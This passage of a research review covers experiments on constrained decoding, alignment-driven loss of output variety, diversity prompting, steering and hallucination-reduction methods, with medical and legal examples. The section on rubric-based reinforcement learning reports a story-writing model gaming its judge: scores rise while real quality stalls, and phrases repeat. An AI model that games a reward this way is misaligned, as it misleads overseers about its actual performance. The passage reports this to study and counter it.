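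Two studies from 2026 reported losses in tasks closer to everyday use. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Across five kinds of puzzle, enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without the schema were in records that software could not read.

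Ray's calendar test is more worrying. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

*ExtractBench*, by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), tested six leading models of late 2025 on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, including loan contracts of 100 pages or more. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 outputs were valid, compared with 77 in the providers' own schema-enforcing modes. Most of the net loss came from a single résumé schema, which had yielded 26 valid outputs in prompt mode but which every provider's system rejected in schema-enforcing mode. On the loan contracts, GPT-5's share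 of correct fields fell from 86.9% in prompt mode to 70.0% in schema-enforcing mode, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. No model produced a valid record in either mode for the largest schema, which has 369 fields.

Against this, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself does no harm. Take a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning, and let Y* be the correct answer, made up of T tokens. Let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t on the way to Y*. Masking divides by Z_t at each step, so the chance of the correct answer becomes

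P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

The inequality holds because no Z_t can be greater than one. If the mask blocks any token at a step toward Y*, the correct answer becomes strictly more likely. The proof assumes that Y* satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, the probability of generating Y* falls to zero.

In the treatment example, the correct field is "7". Its chance is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 without a mask. Z₁ is 1 and Z₂ is 0.9, so masking raises it to 0.40, as the inequality implies, but the output is still wrong more often than right. Exact conditioning would raise the chance to 0.86. If the patient needed one day instead, masking would do better, raising the chance of the correct field from 0.06 to 0.60, while exact conditioning would raise it only to 0.14. Exact conditioning restores the model's own preferences, so its accuracy depends on how accurate those preferences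 are.

The same example shows how researchers can report opposite results for one mask. Without a mask, the model writes "1 week" in 54% of cases, "7" in 36%, "1" in 6% and "7 days" in 4%. A doctor would accept everything except "1", or 94% of the answers, while a strict program would accept only "7", or 36%. With the mask, 40% of the answers are right by either standard. Strict scoring would show a gain of 4 points, and lenient scoring a loss of 54. Under lenient scoring, the assumption behind the inequality fails because the constraint excludes "1 week", a correct answer.

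Nguyen and colleagues use strict scoring rules, which reject, for example, a correct JSON record inside the code-block markers that chatbots often put around JSON. On the school maths problems, Google's Gemma2-9B went from 0% correct to 86.7% when they constrained its JSON output, but only 0.2% of its unconstrained answers had been readable under these rules. Nguyen and colleagues defend the rules because neither the prompt nor the schema allows code-block markers, and they advise developers to write schemas that allow every form they would count as correct.

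Their more informative experiments hold the prompt and the expected format fixed, and separate the effect of constraining the format from the effect of ruling out impossible answers. They ran these on eleven open models, one of which only extracted answers. The format constraint added little when the model already followed the format. The largest gain from ruling out impossible answers was on the last-letter puzzle, where Llama3-8B rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. The model reasoned freely, then had to answer with exactly four letters. In one case a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". When the constraint forced a fourth letter, the model added the missing "a". Most of the evidence for such gains comes from this puzzle and a longer version of it. The inequality explains the gains, because the Z values become smaller as a constraint excludes more wrong answers.

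Nguyen and colleagues also found that models were less accurate when they could not give their natural answer. They asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although the substitutes meant much the same.

Their inequality casts doubt on masking as the explanation for Ray's calendar result. All of that model's unforced entries already satisfied the schema, so a mask built from the same schema would have had almost nothing to block. Something else probably differed between the two runs. The prompt may have been different, or the decoder may have required spacing or a field order that the schema did not. Ray also found that one model's accuracy depended on which of two software packages constrained its output.

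Verma's measurements are harder to reconcile with the view that masking is harmless. Verma tested asking for JSON in the prompt separately from enforcing it in the decoder, on 200 school maths problems with five runs each. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
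| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly and sometimes raised them. Enforcing it lowered Qwen's score by 1.2 points and Llama's by 25.3. These drops are consistent with the inequality, which takes the reasoning as fixed, because a mask over the whole record also affects the reasoning inside it. Llama may also have given many correct answers in a layout that the grammar excluded, like "1 week" in the treatment example. A developer who tested only Qwen would not have seen Llama's much larger drop.

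Asking for a fixed format lowers accuracy more when the problems are harder and the forms longer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models competition-level maths and asked for a detailed JSON record, with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the format, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when asked for the same details in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only 8 of the 36 points lost. Much of the rest came from answers that ran out of space, though GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the space. No decoder enforced the format in these runs, so masking can't be the cause. On school maths, the same formats made little difference to any of the four models, which agrees with Verma's finding that asking for JSON has little effect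 on accuracy on easy problems. On a harder maths competition, even Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of only seven questions.

Both sides recommend letting the model reason in ordinary text and applying the format only to the final answer. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss in Fan's experiment. In a smaller study by Ray, it gave 40.7% correct answers, against 26.8% for a schema that held only the answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with reasoning first and formatting afterwards, with constraints on in both cases. Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on the last-letter puzzle with the reasoning inside JSON and 71.0% with the reasoning first. Nguyen and colleagues reject the claim that masking causes the drop in accuracy, but their results support the complaint that reasoning inside a rigid format can be much worse. A hospital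 or law firm would therefore benefit from considering how much of the model's work takes place inside the format.

### A valid record with the wrong value

Even when a format constraint doesn't change the content of an answer, the content may be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured format and content separately for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return a record that matched the schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid records 99.3% of the time, but it got only 79.8% of individual values exactly right, and only 46.9% of its records were right in every value. The best score of any model for exact values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

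The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American", and correct items in the wrong order also count as wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words. The company that made the benchmark also ranks its own model in it. But strict scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, because some of the errors are invented details. One record describes a person as an "American country music artist" where the source says only "country music artist", and the record's format doesn't show that the model added the nationality.

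*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Constrained decoding raised the rate of valid records to 100% for all five models, from as low as 78.6%. It also improved the content, mostly by correcting data types. For example, two models had written the price on a receipt as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required a number, and the values were correct once the decoder enforced the number. With one of the two decoders tested, the content score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 77.1% to 98.6%, while an unconstrained model three times its size scored 77.7%.

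Some errors remained. One task required the model to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model only called the search function, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a list with a single call. Another model made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked that the email had a body, and a schema can check little more than that.

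Verma found the same division in a test of function calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy of about 55%. The test also included requests for which no function was suitable. Mistral correctly made no call in only 46% of these cases, compared with 79% for Llama and 91.5% for Qwen3-8B. A record with a compulsory dose field creates a similar problem. If the chart does not state the dose and the schema does not allow "unknown", the decoder forces the model to write a number.

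Enforcing a format can also make errors harder to notice. When a model writes a malformed record, the receiving software rejects it and someone notices the problem. In Ray's puzzle tests, the share of outputs that were well formed but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% once the decoder enforced the schema. In the hospital's prescription format, "10 mg, daily" is a valid entry, so the pharmacy's computer would accept it even for a drug meant to be taken weekly.

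A developer can put more knowledge into the schema. If a database lists the permitted frequencies for each drug, software can build a separate schema for each drug, so the decoder can't write "daily" for a weekly one. Nguyen and colleagues got their largest gains from this kind of constraint. Such a schema still allows a dose that is within the permitted range but wrong for the patient, and it blocks a specialist's justified exception if the database doesn't include that exception. For a legal citation, a pattern for volume, reporter and page only ensures that the citation looks real. A schema that lists the cases found in a search ensures that the cited case exists, but not that it supports the argument, so some systems check the meaning separately.

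## Experiments on instructions, training and sampling

A schema or grammar can ensure that an output includes a dose field, but not that an explanation is clear, a poem is original or a list of diagnoses is broad. For these qualities, developers rely on soft constraints: alignment training, instructions, changes to the model's internal states, and sampling settings. Experiments since 2025 show that alignment training makes models more useful but also makes their answers to the same request more alike. Researchers disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth keeping and whether a better prompt can restore it.

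### How a reward concentrates probability

Alignment training usually takes a base model, which has had only general training, through up to three further steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate selected example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

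A common version of this training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. If p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution gives y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose a base model asked for a poem about coffee writes an original poem 80% of the time and a pleasant one 20% of the time, and raters score pleasant poems one point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a pleasant poem by about 7.4, which raises its share of the output to 65%. With β = 0.25, the share rises to 93%, so few users will see an original poem.

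Training can narrow the output even when the answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to give familiar text higher ratings, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus α × log p(y), where α is the strength of the bias. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

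p(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

This works like lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. If three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 5, training changes them to about 92%, 7% and 1%.

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable answer in a pair more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. The evidence is indirect, because more usual wording may also be clearer, and a rater who rewards clarity isn't making a mistake.

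### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned version, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so alignment training seems to have amplified an existing preference. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the aligned models' sequences most often contained no repeats, whereas ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three.

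The models then played two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The table shows the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the larger models. Tulu is a set of alignment recipes from other developers.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
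| Tulu, fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Ordinary software can supply random numbers, so these results are mainly useful for diagnosing the models. The poetry test is closer to creative work. West and Potts collected four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the base model and two aligned ones, and paid people to compare them in pairs. One group judged originality, another pleasantness, and a third chose the poem they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), and the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Training on such preferences would therefore push a model towards pleasant poems. The test was small, with five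 poems per model on each topic.

### Measuring the narrowing with a branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the same effect in the probabilities themselves. Their branching factor is, roughly, the number of next tokens that a model is effectively choosing between at an average step. The calculation starts from the entropy H of the model's outputs, which is −Σ p ln p, added up over all possible outputs. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely outputs that would be just as uncertain. If an output has N tokens, the branching factor is

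B = exp(H / N)

For example, suppose an answer has two tokens, and a base model chooses between four equally likely first tokens and then two equally likely second tokens. The eight possible answers are equally likely, so exp(H) is 8 and B is √8, or about 2.8. Suppose that after alignment, one first token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, and the two second tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The entropy is then 0.168 + 0.325 = 0.493, so exp(H) is about 1.6 and B is about 1.3. All eight answers are still possible, but there is less uncertainty than in a choice between two equally likely answers.

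There are too many possible long texts to list, so Yang and colleagues estimated the entropy from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment usually cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth. At the start of an answer, the branching factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. Alignment affected it more than the model's size, the model's generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. The branching factor also tended to fall as the text went on, in both base and aligned models.

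These results help to explain why temperature has less effect on aligned models. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and maths questions, first at temperature 0.6 with the least likely tokens removed, then at temperature 1 with every token allowed. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its aligned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Smaller aligned models are less stable. The accuracy of one with 8 billion parameters fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

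The branching factor reflects differences in wording as well as in ideas. Even a factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens corresponds to about 80 million equally likely texts, most of which could be rewordings of a single idea. The branching factor is therefore a broader measure than diversity, which concerns content.

Yang and colleagues also had a large base model generate text while a small aligned model supplied a single word wherever the base model had low confidence. The branching factor soon dropped. They infer that alignment mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. If so, a different prompt may still be able to reach the other paths.

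### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A loss of variety in a model's answers does no harm if the lost answers were wrong. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, distinguished the loss of wrong answers from the loss of valid alternatives. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. For 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

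Two lines of Olmo 3 went through all three steps of alignment training (fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) and kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. The first learned from the reasoning of two other models and lost 62% in fine-tuning. The second learned from broader sources and lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. A third line went straight to reinforcement learning. It kept 93% of the variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% and 80% for the other two lines.

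Karouzos and colleagues then measured variety among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. For requests with precise formatting rules, 83% of the loss of variety remained, so training had mostly removed acceptable alternatives. The share was 57% to 64% on maths. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%, so training had mostly removed mistakes there.

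Training can also make the wording of stories more varied while their content becomes more alike. In the first line, a score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct phrases would therefore have shown a gain in variety. The stories did get better according to a judge model, which preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

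Narrowing is most harmful when a model's most likely answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the majority of 16 answers was less accurate than using the model's single most likely answer. Majority voting also helped little when the most likely answer was right. On school maths, it raised the first line's score by 0.4 points, compared with 24 for the base model, because 16 near-copies contain little more information than one answer.

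### Do different models give the same answers?

Asking several models may not give a user much more variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers to score how similar any two answers were, with 1 as the closest match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and most models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

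Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs were above 0.8 even with settings meant to increase variety, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

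Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 90% of the answers used a river. In answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% did, and the rest used many rarer ideas. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

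### Getting variety back

Raising the temperature does not reliably restore variety. Jiang and colleagues' 61% comes from a test at temperature 2.0 with min-p, a rule that drops tokens far less likely than the top one. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller test with a similar result. When Llama 3.3 was repeatedly asked to name one destination for travellers from a particular airport, its answers were concentrated on very few places at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. A single request for a probability distribution over destinations produced a much broader range.

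Verbalized sampling uses this second kind of request. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely list of five contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues compared three prompts, using each to produce the same number of answers. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that differ more in meaning, and averaged the scores over several models.

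| Task | One answer at a time | Lists of five | Lists of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters scored how different two outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4, and their scores put the three prompts in the same order. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01. In every row of the table, asking for lists accounts for more of the improvement than adding probabilities does. Both kinds of list lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, though less in larger models.

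*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities. In one test, models had to list as many valid answers to a question as they could, up to 100. GPT-4o covered 92.8% when prompted only for all the answers, and 87.2% when also prompted for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

The stated probabilities are estimates that may not match how often the model would give each answer, but they can still be useful. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that models tend to describe how a population would answer a question more accurately than they reproduce that spread of answers in repeated runs. *CogGym* (2026) reports the same for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in most of its experiments. However, a doctor should not read "12%" beside a diagnosis as the patient's risk. Prompts for variety may also work poorly with retrieval, which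 medical and legal tools depend on. *DIVERGE* (2026), a study of answers to open-ended questions, found that simply adding such prompts to a retrieval system gave poor results.

### Steering by instruction and by activation

A user can also ask for originality directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic, on 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model to act as a poet with startling imagery. Another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Each rewording produced more varied answers than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across three measures of variety.

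The gain was smaller when a language model labelled the main idea of each answer. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. With the instructions, the typical answer was between three-quarters and three times its original length, and the share of answers that the labeller could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were good.

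Activation steering tries to reach a target without words. If v is the average difference in internal states between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, developers replace the current state h, a list of numbers, with

h + c·v

where c sets the strength. Suppose h has only two numbers, and averages (3, 1) in formal answers and (1, 1) in casual ones. Then v is (2, 0). If the current state is (1, 4), a strength of 1 moves it to (3, 4), which is as formal as the average formal answer. A strength of 5 moves it to (11, 4), which may be far from any state that occurs in normal text, and the writing can then break down.

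The direction v is an average over many examples, so it can capture a general quality such as formality better than an exact wording. This may explain why the simple version in Xu and colleagues' tests did badly on exact words. Instructions are imprecise too, as Cheng and colleagues found when they asked for a specific level of formality. Either method might suit the tone of a letter to a patient, but neither is precise enough to control the dose it states.

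### Rewards with and without an exact check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, either by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running tests on code. The check takes little computation, gives the same result every time and isn't affected by a confident tone. Training this way can still reduce variety. In Karouzos and colleagues' second line of models, training with checkable rewards removed 37% of the base model's variety on school maths, as probability concentrated on the most common correct method. The effect depends on the reward. Among the models that went straight to reinforcement learning, those rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

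No program can check whether a story is moving or an explanation is kind, so developers often have a judge model score each answer against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and found that models' scores matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed or where the answers were about equally good. Part of this drop is expected, because when answers differ little in quality, chance accounts for more of the differences in their ratings. But if a judge model gives different scores to equally good answers, training on those scores will remove some of those answers for no reason.

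Training can also raise a judge's scores without improving the writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write fiction, using a judge that scored the stories against a fixed rubric. The judge's scores kept rising, but a separate evaluation stopped showing improvement after a few hundred steps. The trained model repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted text in other languages. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

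Their method changes the target before the model can exploit it. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. It compares answers in pairs, because it is easier to say which of two stories is better than to give one story an exact score. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats. Every 100 steps the method adds a new criterion, which receives half of the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. With eight answers and three criteria, an answer that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion, and three and six of them on the older two, earns

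½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 6/7 ≈ 0.68

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The entropy of the trained model's output stayed at 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% with the fixed rubric. Entropy reflects variation in wording as well as in ideas, so this result doesn't show that the stories had more varied plots. The trained model won 40% of comparisons with an untrained model twice its size.

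Motwani and colleagues also tried adding a reward for exploration, meant to keep a model trying new kinds of output, but it did not reliably improve the writing. The share of comparisons won against the original model fell from 69.3% to 48.9% on one writing benchmark and from 73.9% to 60.0% on another. The score on a third rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2.

The method also worked on HealthBench, a test of health conversations with detailed criteria for good answers. It raised the score by 14.6% over the original model's, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. On criteria that several medical professionals had confirmed, the gains were 25.4% with the method and 7.5% with the fixed rubric. Most of the benefit remained when the judge gave ordinary scores instead of comparing pairs. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, since it is easier to settle whether an answer lists all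 the side effects of a treatment than whether a story has a clear plot. But a judge model still decides whether the criteria are met, so a good score is weaker evidence than a check against a drug's label.

### What narrowing could do to diagnoses and legal arguments

None of these experiments counted the diagnoses or legal arguments that alignment training removes. Under the formula for typicality bias, the effect of training may depend on which answer the base model already favours. Suppose a drug should be taken weekly, the base model answers "weekly" 60% of the time and "daily" 40% of the time, and raters can't tell which is right. With γ = 3, training raises "weekly" to 77%, which makes the answers both more consistent and more often valid. If the base model favours "daily" by the same margin, training lowers "weekly" from 40% to 23%.

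The loss could be greater for a differential diagnosis. Suppose a doctor asks for one possible cause of a patient's chest pain, and the base model names a heart attack 55% of the time, acid reflux 25%, a strained muscle 15% and a torn aorta 5%. All four are worth considering. In 20 separate attempts, there is a 64% chance that the torn aorta comes up at least once. If training sharpens these probabilities with γ = 3, the torn aorta falls to about 0.07% of answers, and its chance of coming up in 20 attempts falls to about 1%. Similarly, a lawyer who asked repeatedly for one defence might keep getting the standard one.

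A doctor or lawyer would usually ask for a list, and the tests of list prompts suggest that this recovers much of the variety. Nearly all the experiments measured how much separate answers differ, but a differential diagnosis needs variety within one answer. A model could give every doctor the same list and still be useful, provided that the list included the torn aorta. A rubric could reward answers that name the dangerous causes as well as the common ones. In law, it could reward drafts that cover the alternative defences and the other side's strongest case.

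## Experiments on retrieval and self-checking

Alignment training changes how a model answers in general, but a nurse or a lawyer needs a particular fact to be right. To reduce factual errors, developers can fetch documents for the model to use, have the model question its own draft, or adjust the probability of each token as the model writes. Experiments have found that some of these soft constraints make a model less creative and some don't. Mohsin and colleagues propose that accuracy and creativity always trade off, which would mean that all three methods reduce creativity.

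### How the methods work

Retrieval supplies the model with documents. Suppose a nurse asks how often a patient should take a certain drug:

1. Software has already split the hospital's drug labels into short passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. It turns the nurse's question into a list of the same kind.
3. It finds the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's.
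4. It adds those passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

The answer can be wrong if the search returns the label of a similar drug (step 3) or if the model doesn't use the right label (step 4). Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They found that a model with retrieval produced more factual, specific and diverse text than a comparable model without it.

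Chain of Verification uses no documents. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a request for politicians born in New York:

1. Draft: the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. Question: it writes questions that would test the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
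3. Answer: it answers each question separately, and gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Revise: it writes a new list, which keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The method relies on models answering short questions more accurately than long ones. In a test with lists of this kind, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Hiding the draft from the model during the third step also matters, because models tend to repeat their own errors. Yes-or-no questions worked less well, and in some examples ChatGPT agreed with whatever the question stated.

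Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, an early open model. On the lists, the best version of the method cut wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. On biographies, the share of facts that an automatic checker could confirm rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to about 9.3 confirmed facts per biography before and 8.8 after, so the method removed mostly errors. Losing about a third of the correct names, as happened on the lists, would be more serious in a differential diagnosis, where a doctor needs a complete list.

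The same model writes and checks the answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields the model may confirm its own mistakes because it lacks the knowledge to notice them.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", works on single tokens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can compute which token the model would choose after any of them. In an example from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, the plausible but wrong answer "Seattle" has a similar probability in every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later layers. At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, and gives each token t the score

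log q_late(t) − log q_early(t)

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 40%, and the early layer gives them 50% and 5%. The ratios of late to early probability are 1 and 8, so "Seattle" falls to 11% and "Olympia" rises to 89%. A very unlikely token could have a high ratio by accident, so DoLa blocks every token whose probability in the final layer is less than a tenth of the top token's.

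Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa with four Llama models on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points, partly because the models answered more often. The 33-billion-parameter model declined to answer 38.1% of the questions without DoLa and 8.2% with it, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. DoLa cannot correct a falsehood that the model learned in training.

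### What happened to creativity

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (December 2025) compared these methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had expected all three methods to suppress creativity. They distinguished convergent creativity (solving a problem correctly within its rules) from divergent creativity (producing different or unusual ideas).

One benchmark, NeoCoder, contains 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions. Up to five constraints can be added to a problem, each forbidding a particular programming technique. The score for divergent creativity is the share of techniques in the model's program that appear in none of the human solutions. In the other benchmark, CS4, a model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. CS4 measures diversity by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences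 that are unique.

The table shows the change in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method. The researchers averaged three runs for each figure.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | about −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
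| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method. The effects on divergent creativity were also small in absolute terms. The largest gain for any model was a relative increase of 12.5%, which would raise a score of 0.200 to 0.225. Many of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that questioning a draft makes a model consider more alternatives, but they did not test which step caused the gain. Any second attempt might have had a similar effect. To study DoLa, they trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer whether an output would be creative. Early layers predicted this better than later ones. DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions, so it may remove some of what makes the output unusual. When the researchers instead strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened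 the five least associated, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall. DoLa's cut-off for unlikely tokens may also reduce creativity, because it blocks rare words as well as wrong ones.

The retrieval result is weak evidence about retrieval in general. The search returned three passages from a collection of coding tutorials, library documentation and programs, but the problems were written as little stories. The researchers think the passages often lacked the idea needed to solve the problem, though they did not measure how relevant the passages were.

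The divergent creativity score for programming does not require the program to work, so a broken program that uses an unusual technique scores well. The score for stories counts repeated wording, so two stories that tell the same plot in different words could both score highly. The study did not check whether the methods reduced hallucination on these tasks, so it cannot show how much accuracy a user gains for each loss of variety. Its tasks, programming puzzles and short stories, also do not resemble a differential diagnosis or a legal brief.

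### Patient summaries that became more accurate and harder to read

In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (October 2026), Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber measured accuracy and style on the same texts. They generated 500 artificial menstrual health records, with fields such as cycle day, sleep and heart rate. Each of three models then summarized each record for the patient using three different prompts, producing 4,500 summaries.

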